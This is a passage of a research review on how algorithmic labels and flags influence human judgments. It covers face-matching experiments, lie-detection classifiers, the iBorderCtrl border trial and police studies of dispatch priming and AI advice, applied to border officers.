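A lower threshold for answering "same" made each such answer weaker evidence, as in Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners. Without a label, volunteers answered "same" to 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. After a "same" label, they did so for 72% and 25%, and the ratio fell to 2.9. An officer's confirmation of a match already on the screen would presumably be weaker evidence too.

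*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 150 volunteers and added a digital mask to one face in some of the pairs. The labels moved the volunteers' threshold by 0.21 standard deviations without masks and by 0.45 with them. Masks reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people who judged masked faces were as confident as those who judged unmasked ones.

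In a second study, which used masked faces, Barragan and colleagues told 497 volunteers that the algorithm was either 95% or 65% accurate, although half of the labels were wrong. The labels then moved the threshold by only 0.25 in the 95% group and 0.16 in the 65% group. The researchers concluded that reminding reviewers of errors protects them. That conclusion depends on comparing two separate studies, and only the 65% group differed significantly from the masked group in the first. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the stated accuracy for 94 participants and found no significant difference between 95%, 70% and no figure at all. Participants did worse with wrong predictions than with no prediction.

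### Yes-or-no results and similarity scores

Most of these experiments used invented labels, but Mueller and colleagues used a real system's output on 160 pairs of faces. The pairs were chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, and 10% showed different people. The system got every pair right. Participants judged each pair first without the system's result and then with it. Fifty-four participants saw the result as a similarity score, and another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

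Participants who saw the system's score and those who saw only its yes-or-no result improved by about the same amount. Nobody reached the 100% accuracy they would have achieved by always following the system. Participants who saw a score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the system's threshold, while those who saw only a yes-or-no result changed theirs as much for doubtful pairs as for clear ones.

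The yes-or-no group also leaned further towards answering "match". The lean appeared early in the session, in the first answers they gave for each pair, before seeing the system's result. Another 111 people, who saw no system output, leaned towards "match" about as far, so the lean is not clear evidence that earlier results carried over to the next face. People may drift towards "match" whenever nearly every pair matches, and the scores may have reduced that drift.

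Mueller's system made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch them. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 75 participants by adding a similarity score to a yes-or-no prediction. Accuracy rose by about 1%, but the score did not help when the prediction was wrong.

### Random scores, random biographies

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested 149 American adults in a simulation of the kind of candidate search that the FBI runs for CBP. Each volunteer saw a surveillance-camera image of a robber and photographs of three men whom a facial recognition program had supposedly found, none of whom was the robber. They rated each man's resemblance to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of the men or "none of them".

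In one search, three men were shown with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 that had nothing to do with their faces. The man with the score of 98 was rated 4.21 for resemblance on average, compared with 3.58 for the man with 90 and 3.20 for the man with 84 (p < 0.001). But the scores had no effect on whom people identified. Of the 110 volunteers who picked someone, about a third picked each man.

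In the other search, the researchers randomly assigned a biography to each man. One biography listed convictions for similar crimes, one said the man was already in prison when the robbery happened, and one said he had served in the Coast Guard. This time the volunteers' choices varied with the biography. Of the 84 who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 26% the man in prison and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. The average resemblance ratings were much closer together, at 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14 respectively.

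The evidence that the biographies changed how the faces looked is therefore weak. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05. In the published reviews of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, one reviewer complained that this result had been interpreted as significant. The final text calls it non-significant "but marginal", though the abstract still reports the effect on resemblance as a finding. That finding rests on a planned comparison between the convicted man and the veteran (p = 0.028). Stewart and Kukucka made two such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would raise the figure to 0.056. The effect on identifications was well within the 0.05 limit (p = 0.002).

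The reviewers had other objections. Each volunteer did each search only once and had no chance to learn how reliable the program was. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed an attention check, but only 21 people passed, so they kept everybody. All the men in the score search were white and all those in the biography search were Black, while most of the volunteers were white. The race of the faces could explain why the two searches gave different results. The man with 98 always appeared first and the man with 84 last, so the top man may have been rated higher partly because of his position on the page.

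The result for the prisoner is perhaps the most relevant to border records. He could not have committed the robbery, and 22 people still chose him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive volunteers noticed that he had been in prison but missed the dates. An officer skimming Marques's record could make a similar mistake, noticing that she had been through secondary inspection but missing that it cleared her.

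### Hurry, doubt and bad advice

Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger for border officers, who must do more in that time than check the face. In their experiment, 129 American residents judged whether 78 pairs of faces matched, with each pair shown for two, five or ten seconds. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, then answered again without another look at the faces.

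The system's answers raised overall accuracy from 65% to 79%. Volunteers changed their answers on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for ten. Relying more on the system after two seconds was partly sensible, because the volunteers' first answers were worse and there were more errors to correct.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, its answer made people less accurate at every speed. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting level after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. People in a hurry may accept more of a system's errors, but the difference between speeds was not significant, and each volunteer saw only two errors at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, which used a test that was too easy, found no significant effects of time pressure on reliance.

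Volunteers' confidence in their first answer had a clearer effect. Those who had called it a guess switched to the system's answer about 30% of the time, compared with about 7% for those who had called it definite. Confidence therefore gives some protection against a wrong label, although about a quarter of the "definite" first answers were wrong.

Difficulty has a similar effect to doubt. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) gave 320 volunteers from five European countries 30 pairs of faces each. The volunteers answered, saw a machine's suggestion with its similarity score, and could then change their answer. The researchers made some of the machines perform badly on purpose.

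| Machine's accuracy | Volunteers' accuracy on normal pairs, before and after | Volunteers' accuracy on hard pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71%, then 80% | 58%, then 65% |
| 50% | 69%, then 66% | 55%, then 56% |
| 5% | 64%, then 61% | 54%, then 38% |

On normal pairs, people largely resisted the worst machine. On hard pairs, it lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, while the best machine raised it by only seven. This gap is partly because there were more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct, but the rates also differed. The worst machine caused a net loss of about 30% of the right answers, while the best produced a net correction of about 17% of the wrong ones.

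Anyone who noticed that the worst machine was nearly always wrong could have scored 95% by reversing its answers. But on hard pairs, volunteers found accurate and inaccurate machines about equally useful. To notice that a machine is wrong, people need some independent idea of the right answer, which they lack when the pair is hard.

Another machine started at 95% accuracy and ended at 5%. On normal pairs, its suggestions lowered accuracy from 71% to 67% among volunteers who were not told of any change, and from 70% to 69% among those who were told each time the machine changed. The difference is small, and all of these figures are rough because each group had only 20 people. The result still fits Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, in which early success also left people vulnerable to later errors.

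### When a label does more good than harm

Labels raise accuracy when they are right and lower it when they are wrong, so their net effect depends on how often the system errs. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, volunteers switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. That is 11 corrections for each new error, mainly because the system was right 12 times as often as it was wrong. Volunteers switched to the system's answer on 16% of the pairs it labelled correctly and 18% of those it labelled wrongly. If those rates stayed the same, labels would improve accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 52% of the time.

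This is a strong argument for showing officers the result, but a label can be usually wrong even when overall accuracy is high. Fysh and Bindemann cite projections by the EU's border agency that automated gates would wrongly accept 0.1% of impostors and wrongly reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. As with the courier rule, the base rate matters. If one traveller in 1,000 were an impostor, a gate that performed as projected, with the lower 5% rate of wrongful rejection, would classify about 95% of travellers correctly, yet 98% of the people it rejected would be genuine passport holders.

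An officer who had learned to trust the gate after thousands of correct acceptances might give such a rejection far too much weight. Howard and colleagues instead expect that officers will get used to explaining away false rejections and will overrule true ones as well. Which habit develops probably depends on whether officers find out how the cases ended.

The experiments also cast doubt on the usual reason for having a person check the machine. Hua's volunteers reached 79% accuracy with the system's help, while the system alone scored 92.3%. They overruled many of its right answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. People and algorithms can do better together if they judge separately. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* cites a study in which combining one facial examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy.

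Real errors may also be harder to catch than invented ones. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers unlabelled pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches from a lower security setting and 21% of those from the highest one tested, which matches only very similar faces. They may have missed so few partly because nine of their 12 pairs showed different people. They also rejected a third of the true matches.

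A strict setting is still safer overall. It produces about a hundredth as many false matches, and people miss them about two and a half times as often, so roughly a fortieth as many get past both the algorithm and the person. But an officer would see these pairs already labeled "match" on the screen, and would presumably miss more of them than the volunteers did.

### Changed perception or deference

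Hua's experiment shows deference most clearly. The faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so the answer could not change what the volunteers looked at. Mueller's and Estévez-Almenzar's participants also answered before they saw any advice, but they may have changed their answers either out of deference or because they looked at the faces again.

The studies by Fysh and Bindemann, by Howard, and by Barragan all showed the label and the faces together, so the label could have altered perception. The main result in Howard's and Barragan's studies was a shifted threshold, which deference to the label would also produce. For Barragan's masked faces, the label may have done more than shift the threshold, because discrimination was 1.19 with "different" labels and only 0.67 with "same" labels, but the margins of error overlap.

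Stewart and Kukucka came closest to measuring perception, because they asked about resemblance separately from identity. A high score raised the resemblance ratings but did not change the identity choices, which should also have changed if volunteers were simply deferring to the score. Even so, a volunteer may move a rating towards a number on the screen without seeing the face any differently, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study may have done with their tumour-cell estimates.

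How people search is better evidence of confirmation bias than the answers and ratings they give. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners computer-generated candidate lists in a shuffled order. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. The list had changed how they searched the evidence, which is part of confirmation bias. The face-matching studies collected answers and ratings but did not track where people looked.

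### From volunteers to passport officers

The reviewer who criticised Stewart and Kukucka for using untrained people also said that quick, intuitive comparisons resemble a passport officer's work more than a forensic examiner's. The experiments are therefore more relevant to borders than to crime laboratories, where examiners can spend weeks on a pair of faces and tend to be more cautious than novices.

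Training and experience may not protect officers from a misleading label. Stewart and Kukucka found only one study that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased. In that study, misleading information affected crime scene investigators as much as students. Experience improves accuracy only if people learn when they were wrong, and an officer who lets an impostor through may never find out.

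The booth differs from the laboratory in other ways. An officer can ask Marques to take off her glasses, feel the passport's paper and put questions to her. Mistakes have consequences, which may make officers more careful with a label or more afraid to overrule it. Impostors are also far rarer at the border than mismatched pairs are in any of these experiments. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatched, but a quarter when half of the pairs were. Kokje and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy, but their condition with the fewest mismatches had only two.

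The experiments are therefore a better guide to when a label will sway an officer than to how much it will. They also test a judgment that the officer can partly check by looking. When a flag suggests that Marques is smuggling or lying, her face and manner give the officer much less to check it against than even a hard pair of photographs does. If people follow bad advice most readily when they can't judge for themselves, flags of that kind could sway officers more.

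## Lie-detection labels in the laboratory and in border trials

Untrained people correctly told lies from true statements only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to an analysis of past experiments cited in *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024). Even so, when a machine labels a statement a lie in experiments, many people ignore the label, while others follow it almost every time. Their response seems to depend on whether they asked for the label and when they saw it.

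### Who follows a verdict of "lie"

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe something they really planned to do the next weekend, and then to pass off another participant's plan as their own, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. The researchers used the resulting 1,536 statements to train and test a lie-detection classifier based on Google's language model BERT. It correctly classified 66.9% of the statements it had not seen.

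The researchers then recruited 2,040 Americans as judges. Each judge read one statement, decided whether it was a lie and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. The judges knew that half of the statements in the pool were lies, and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions. One group heard nothing about a classifier, and another saw the classifier's verdict automatically. A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05. The last group received the same offer, but anyone who accepted it learned that the verdict was unavailable and got a refund.

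| Condition | Judges who accused the writer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Verdict for sale | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| Verdict offered but blocked | 23.1% | 48.4% |

Judges without the classifier accused fewer than one writer in five, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe people "truth bias". Showing every judge the classifier's verdict raised both accusations and accuracy. Only 40.2% of the judges who saw a "lie" verdict they hadn't requested made an accusation, compared with 13.0% of those who saw "truth".

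Just under a third of the judges who could buy the verdict did so, and they followed it far more closely. Of these buyers, 84.9% (90 of 106) accused the writer when the verdict was "lie", and 5.6% (3 of 54) did so when it was "truth".

Most of the increase in accusations among buyers must have come from the verdict itself, rather than from suspicion they already had. Buyers in the blocked condition, who asked for a verdict but did not get one, accused 28.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for judges who had not asked, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Buyers who received a verdict accused 58.1% of the time. Merely knowing about the classifier, as buyers in the blocked condition did, had no significant effect on accusations. Buyers may still have trusted the classifier more than other people did, since judges who thought it better than themselves at the task were more likely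 to ask for it.

The gap between 84.9% and 40.2% still needs explaining. Von Schenk and colleagues argue that people who would never have asked for the verdict ignored it. The figures are consistent with this. If a third of the judges who saw the verdict automatically behaved like the buyers, the other two thirds must have accused about 20% of the time after "lie" and 17% after "truth", so the verdict hardly affected them. But the same judge may also follow a verdict more readily after asking and paying for it, because doing so commits them to using it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

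Border officers mostly see flags they didn't ask for, as the less compliant judges did. An officer who runs an extra search on a traveller may be more like the buyers, and may give the result more weight because they requested it.

### What the verdict would be worth at a border

Following a "lie" verdict was the buyers' best way to earn the £0.50, because lies made up half of the pool and the verdict was therefore right 63% of the time. Doing the same at a border would be a serious mistake, because liars are presumably much rarer there.

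The classifier correctly labelled 80.8% of the lies but only 52.9% of the true statements, so it flagged 47.1% of honest writers. If 100 of 10,000 travellers lied, it would flag 81 of them and 4,659 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so only about 1.7% of the people it flagged would be lying. A flag on Ana Marques's account of her trip would therefore raise the chance that she was lying from 1% to 1.7%. Officers who followed "lie" verdicts as often as the buyers did would accuse 69 liars and nearly 4,000 honest travellers.

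A "truth" verdict is stronger evidence, because it would lower the chance from 1% to under 0.4%, so this classifier would be more useful for clearing travellers than for accusing them.

BERT dates from 2018, and a newer model may do better, but it would need to do much better. If one traveller in 100 lies, a model that catches the same share of lies as BERT could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of honest people for half of its flags to be right.

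### People who overrule the machine

An earlier experiment had suggested that people would make poor use of a lie detector's advice. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 true and false accounts of people's plans for the coming week and trained software to tell them apart by the kinds of words they contained. They hoped that human judges would add knowledge of the world, which the software lacked. For example, a person might notice that a visitor to London planned to take the Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station.

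The 586 judges rated accounts on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". For some, the slider started in the middle and they received no advice. For the others, it started at the software's estimate, and some of them could move it freely while the rest could move it by no more than ten points.

| Who judged | Correct overall | Lies recognised | True accounts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
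| Software alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the software | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the software did no better than people who never saw its estimate. They mostly moved the slider towards "truthful", whether or not the account was true. They also did not help with accounts for which the software's estimate was uncertain, where a second opinion should have been most useful.

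Whether this counts as a loss of accuracy depends on the base rate. If one traveller in 100 lied, the software alone would judge about 60% of travellers correctly, and the people who overruled it would judge about 75% correctly, because they accused fewer honest people. Someone who believed everybody would be right 99% of the time. The more serious problem is that the judges accused 25% of the liars and 24% of the truth-tellers, so their accusations were almost useless as evidence of lying.

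Telling people how accurate the software is does not solve the problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, along with an invented AI's verdicts and its confidence in each. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, which was roughly true in each case. On a 100-point scale, participants rated accounts the AI called deceptive an average of 19 points more truthful than the AI did, but rated those it called truthful only 5 points less truthful. Their ratings differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that an account was deceptive.

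The scale may partly explain the effect of confidence. Participants' sliders started in the middle, so anyone who ignored the AI and stayed near the middle would end up furthest from its most extreme verdicts. But this can't explain why people resisted accusations more than "truthful" verdicts, since both kinds of verdict covered the same range.

Participants with the 89% AI also did worse than the AI alone. The chance that a randomly chosen lie would get a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true account was 90% for the AI and 76% for the participants. Those who thought they were better judges than the AI tended to deviate from it more.

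In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) observed that expert users had not become more accurate as these systems improved. They suggested that experts feel threatened by advice that contradicts their own judgment and defensively dismiss it. In *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011) had users enter their own observations into a decision aid. The users accepted its recommendations more readily, but neither they nor the aid became more accurate.

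Truth bias may not protect travellers from a bad score. The judges in these experiments had to decide whether somebody was lying, whereas a guard only has to decide whether to send the traveller to a second-line check, which is a much milder step. Guards may also have less truth bias than the members of the public who take part in online studies.

### Seeing the flag first

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found that the effect of a flag depended heavily on when people saw it. The experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. Most say they will split, but 46% steal. Viewers guessed the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used the contestants' faces, voices and words, and facts such as their age and the size of the prize,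 was right 65.6% of the time.

In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated how likely each contestant was to steal. Some saw no flags. The others saw flags on four clips, each giving the algorithm's prediction that the contestant was very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three of the four flags were right. About half of this group saw each flag before the clip, and the rest saw it afterwards, on the screen where they entered their estimate.

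| When viewers saw the flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "unlikely" clips | Estimated chance of stealing, "likely" clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.4% | 43.7% | 6 points |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 16 points |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 38 points |

Compared with no flags, flags widened the gap by about 32 points when viewers saw them first and by 10 when viewers saw them last. Both groups ended up with the same information, so a perfectly rational viewer would have given the same estimate in either order.

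Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias. Their result is the closest in this group to a direct test of that bias, but it has another possible explanation. People who watched the clip before seeing the flag became more confident in their own ability and said they relied mainly on their own beliefs. They may therefore have deferred less to the flag, even if seeing the flag first did not change what the other participants noticed in the clip. Ratings of the contestants' sincerity, taken before the late flags appeared, would have helped separate these explanations.

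Early flags also made people more accurate, because most flags were right. On clips flagged as likely steals, viewers were correct 60.9% of the time with an early flag, 46.9% with a late one and 40.7% with none. An agency that wanted officers to follow its flags would show the flags early, but it would then depend heavily on their being right.

The same paper argues that people overruled the software in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study because they saw its estimate only after reading the account. That is possible, but the slider showing the estimate was just below the account, so people could have looked at it first.

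### The iBorderCtrl interview

Border systems usually flag a traveller before an officer assesses them. The clearest example is iBorderCtrl, which the EU funded with €4.5 million from 2016 to 2019 to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes how the system worked for a reporter who crossed from Serbia into Hungary during the trial.

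The traveller logs on to a website from her home computer and uploads a picture of her passport. An animated policeman in uniform then asks her for details such as her surname, her citizenship and the purpose of her trip. She answers aloud while her webcam records her face and eyes, and software analyses the recording for signs of lying. At the end she receives a QR code.

At the border, a guard scans the traveller's code with a tablet, takes her fingerprints and compares the face from the interview with her passport. The tablet shows a score out of 100 and may also class her as medium or high risk, depending on how many of her answers the software has judged false. The guard can therefore see how the software rated the traveller's honesty before asking her any questions. Project documents in AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* confirm that the guard's application was designed to retrieve a risk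 score for each traveller. The system could combine the interview with document checks, other databases and, if the traveller consented, her Twitter account.

One publication from the project proposed an avatar that would act sceptical when an answer seemed wrong. An honest traveller might well tense up in front of a sceptical policeman, and the software would then score a reaction that its avatar had provoked. This would be behavioural confirmation, as in Kassin's interrogation experiment, with an avatar in place of the human interrogator.

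The reporter answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the system had recommended further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw the result only after making a formal request for her data.

Her result was consistent with the developers' laboratory test, in which the software misjudged truthful participants about 24% of the time. If that rate applied to each answer, an honest person would have about four of 16 answers marked false.

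### What the trials measured

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines that laboratory test in detail. The developers had 32 volunteers play truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones learned a false identity and packed a suitcase with a package of soap powder that stood in for drugs. Each volunteer answered 13 questions on camera. The software described each one-second segment of video by 38 features, including blinks, head movements and redness of the face, and learned which combinations went with deception.

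To test the software on people it had not seen before, the developers trained it on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times. On average, the software was right 75.6% of the time for truthful people and 73.7% for deceptive ones, but its accuracy varied widely from person to person. It was right 100% of the time for five of the nine deceptive people and 10% of the time for another. When the same people appeared in both training and testing, accuracy rose to about 95%, probably because the software had learned much more about those particular faces than about lying.

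Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also calculate what share of flagged travellers would be lying if the average accuracy did hold at a border. With five liars in every 100 travellers, the share would be only 13.7%. With one in 100, it would be about 3%.

The trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece could have provided better evidence. According to the project's public summary, border guards tried the system and gave their opinions, and "pilot evaluation and usability testing" produced promising results. AlgorithmWatch reports that the detailed results were still secret more than five years after the project ended. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents, but the EU's court ruled that commercial interests outweighed the public interest in disclosure. Breyer did obtain about 45 heavily censored documents.

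The public summary includes no comparison of guards' decisions with and without the score, although the project could easily have made one by hiding the score for a random half of the travellers. The reporter is the only individual traveller whose outcome is on record, and the guard in that case ignored the recommendation. Since the test was voluntary and the system was still on trial, this case is weak evidence of what guards would do with a score their agency had told them to use.

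AVATAR, an American interview kiosk that relies on eye-tracking, was also tested on the southern US border, and in 2012 its developers tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries. In the laboratory, the developers assigned participants to be guilty or innocent and offered large bonuses to make the lies more realistic. In 2011, the UK Border Agency tried a system at an immigration desk that was meant to detect stress and deception from facial movements and heat. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik wrote that little was known about the outcomes of any of these trials.

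### Whether a face gives a liar away

iBorderCtrl's developers had a reasonable case for trying. The software gave only a probability, and a human guard made the final decision. The project also promised to reduce "subjective errors by human agents", which is an attractive aim if guards spot lies little better than chance.

Minkin and Brandner reply that such a tool is justified only if it beats human experts, and cite a study in which trained parole officers were 76.7% accurate, slightly above the software's average. This is the weaker part of their criticism because it relies on one specially trained group. Loconte and colleagues cite a broader analysis in which expertise, such as a police officer's, made no significant difference. If border guards detect lies about as well as most people, software that was right 75% of the time would beat them comfortably, but there are good reasons to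 doubt that it would be that accurate outside the laboratory.

The theory behind iBorderCtrl comes largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that liars reveal their feelings in facial expressions too brief to control. Other psychologists think these expressions may show suppressed emotion of any kind, and an honest traveller also has feelings to suppress when a police officer doubts her. Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, argue that decades of research have found no behaviour that reliably separates liars from truth-tellers. The expressions last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second, and researchers usually film them at 200 frames a second. iBorderCtrl's software used only 30, so the briefest would appear in about one frame.

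Minkin and Brandner concede that a disputed theory would not matter if the software demonstrably worked. The case for the software then depends entirely on its accuracy, which was measured in the 18 tests on people new to it. Of the 32 volunteers, 22 were men and 22 were white Europeans. Hall and Clapton (2021), in *Programming the machine*, object that software developed on such a group is likely to be inaccurate or biased for everyone else, and the travellers it was meant to screen come from outside the EU.

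Software that analyses words has better support, since reviews of the research agree that the content of a statement can separate lies from truths better than chance. But Loconte and colleagues put the software's accuracy between 60% and 90%, and note that a model trained on one subject often does poorly on another. For example, a classifier trained on lies about weekend plans may be of little use for detecting lies about business trips.

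The guard's final decision is an especially weak check on a face-based score, because the software and the guard are both watching the traveller's manner. If the software flags her for being nervous and the guard then sees that she is nervous, he may count the same evidence twice.

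## Experiments with police, officials and cadets

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. If border officers' training and responsibility keep them from being misled by a wrong flag, the danger is smaller at a border than in the laboratory. Studies of police officers, cadets and public officials suggest that professionals can resist a wrong flag, but mainly when they have good evidence of their own.

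### A warning before the encounter

The closest test of a flag received before an encounter is an experiment by Paul Taylor, a policing researcher and former officer, with 306 serving officers from 18 American agencies. His university announced it in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020).

Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. The officers, who had served 11 years on average, stood one at a time before a simulator screen with a laser training pistol. They all heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. Half of the others then heard, while supposedly on their way, that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

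The screen then showed a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed something at the officer. The object was a phone in about half of the cases and a handgun in the rest. Taylor assigned the videos at random, so the dispatcher's update was often wrong.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
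|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Nothing | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Wrongly warning officers of a gun more than doubled the share who shot a man holding a phone, while correctly reporting a phone cut that share by about four-fifths. Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so these estimates are rough, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

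Despite their years of service, these officers were still influenced by the dispatcher's report. This may be reasonable, because a report of a gun is evidence that there is one, and an officer who waits to be certain may be shot. Taylor considers it unrealistic, and perhaps unreasonable, to expect officers to ignore what dispatchers tell them.

Because every officer shot the man with the gun, the results cannot show whether the warning made officers worse at telling a phone from a gun or only more willing to shoot. Taylor favours confirmation bias as the explanation. In an interview for Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper report on the experiment, he said that officers often explained their decision by the way the man's hand came out of his pocket, and that none mentioned the dispatcher. But officers in all three groups saw the same movement, so it cannot explain why some groups shot so much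 more often than others.

The officers may have seen the movement as more threatening after a warning, or they may have given the reason police learn to give for a shooting. In either case, a report based on their accounts would describe a threatening movement and omit the warning. A booth officer who writes "evasive" without mentioning the flag creates the same kind of record.

A flag's effect could be weaker or stronger at a passport check than in this encounter. It could be weaker because the officer has minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and Taylor advises police to use tactics that give them more time. It could be stronger because the man's phone, once visible, shows what he is holding, while Ana Marques can produce nothing at the booth that proves as clearly that she isn't a smuggler.

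Dispatchers' judgements may also carry over to officers on real calls. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes a 2021 study by Gillooly of calls about mental health and public assault. Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code such a call as high priority if dispatch had already done so. Part of this gap is probably legitimate, since dispatchers presumably give high priority to more serious incidents. But Gillooly recommends clearer definitions to reduce variation between call-takers, which suggests that some codes depend on which call-taker answered.

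### Advice that fits the officer's own view

Taylor's officers knew almost nothing about the man until the dispatcher described him, but experienced officers often already have a view when a computer's advice arrives. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested what happens when the advice conflicts with that view.

Researchers sent an online experiment to about 400 Dutch police officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing). In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would favour. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the favoured place to some officers and the other place to the rest,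 with or without an explanation.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. Advice that matched police judgement scored about 5.3 on average, and advice that went against it scored about 4.9 (p = 0.003). The explanations made no significant difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are prone to confirmation bias when interpreting AI advice and that automation bias is less of a risk, but their figures support a more modest claim. Even unwelcome advice scored well above the midpoint of the trust scale. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.3, so the 0.4-point gap would change those odds by only about 10%. Their analysis also excluded a group that received no advice, so the results do not show how often the advice changed an officer's choice.

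Trusting advice more when it matches one's own view can be reasonable. If officers are usually right about escape routes, a system that agrees with them is more likely to be right too. It is confirmation bias when officers give their first impression more weight than its accuracy justifies. This experiment could not measure that because neither place was known to be correct.

Prejudice can more easily affect how people use advice about a person than advice about a road. In studies that Selten and colleagues discuss, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in a second study, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to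 a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. There was again no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from a person.

Officials may not always behave this way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran that study shortly after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

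Some real decisions fit the pattern. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score for each defendant. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, so those scores helped black defendants less.

At a border, an officer with automation bias would give too much weight to every flag, while an officer who adheres selectively would give too much weight to flags on people they already distrust and may give too little to flags on everyone else. If a system wrongly flagged 100 travellers from each of two groups, and an officer referred 80 people from one group and 40 from the other, the officer would have overruled 40% of the wrong flags. That would look like healthy scepticism in an agency's statistics, even though one group had twice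 as many wrongful referrals as the other.

Telling officers to rely more on their own judgement could reduce automation bias but make selective adherence worse. Selten and colleagues warn that a human reviewer will not correct a system's errors when they match the reviewer's own bias. They add that a carefully tested, unbiased system may fail to persuade the same reviewer, because its fairer advice will seem wrong.

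### Familiarity with AI and military training

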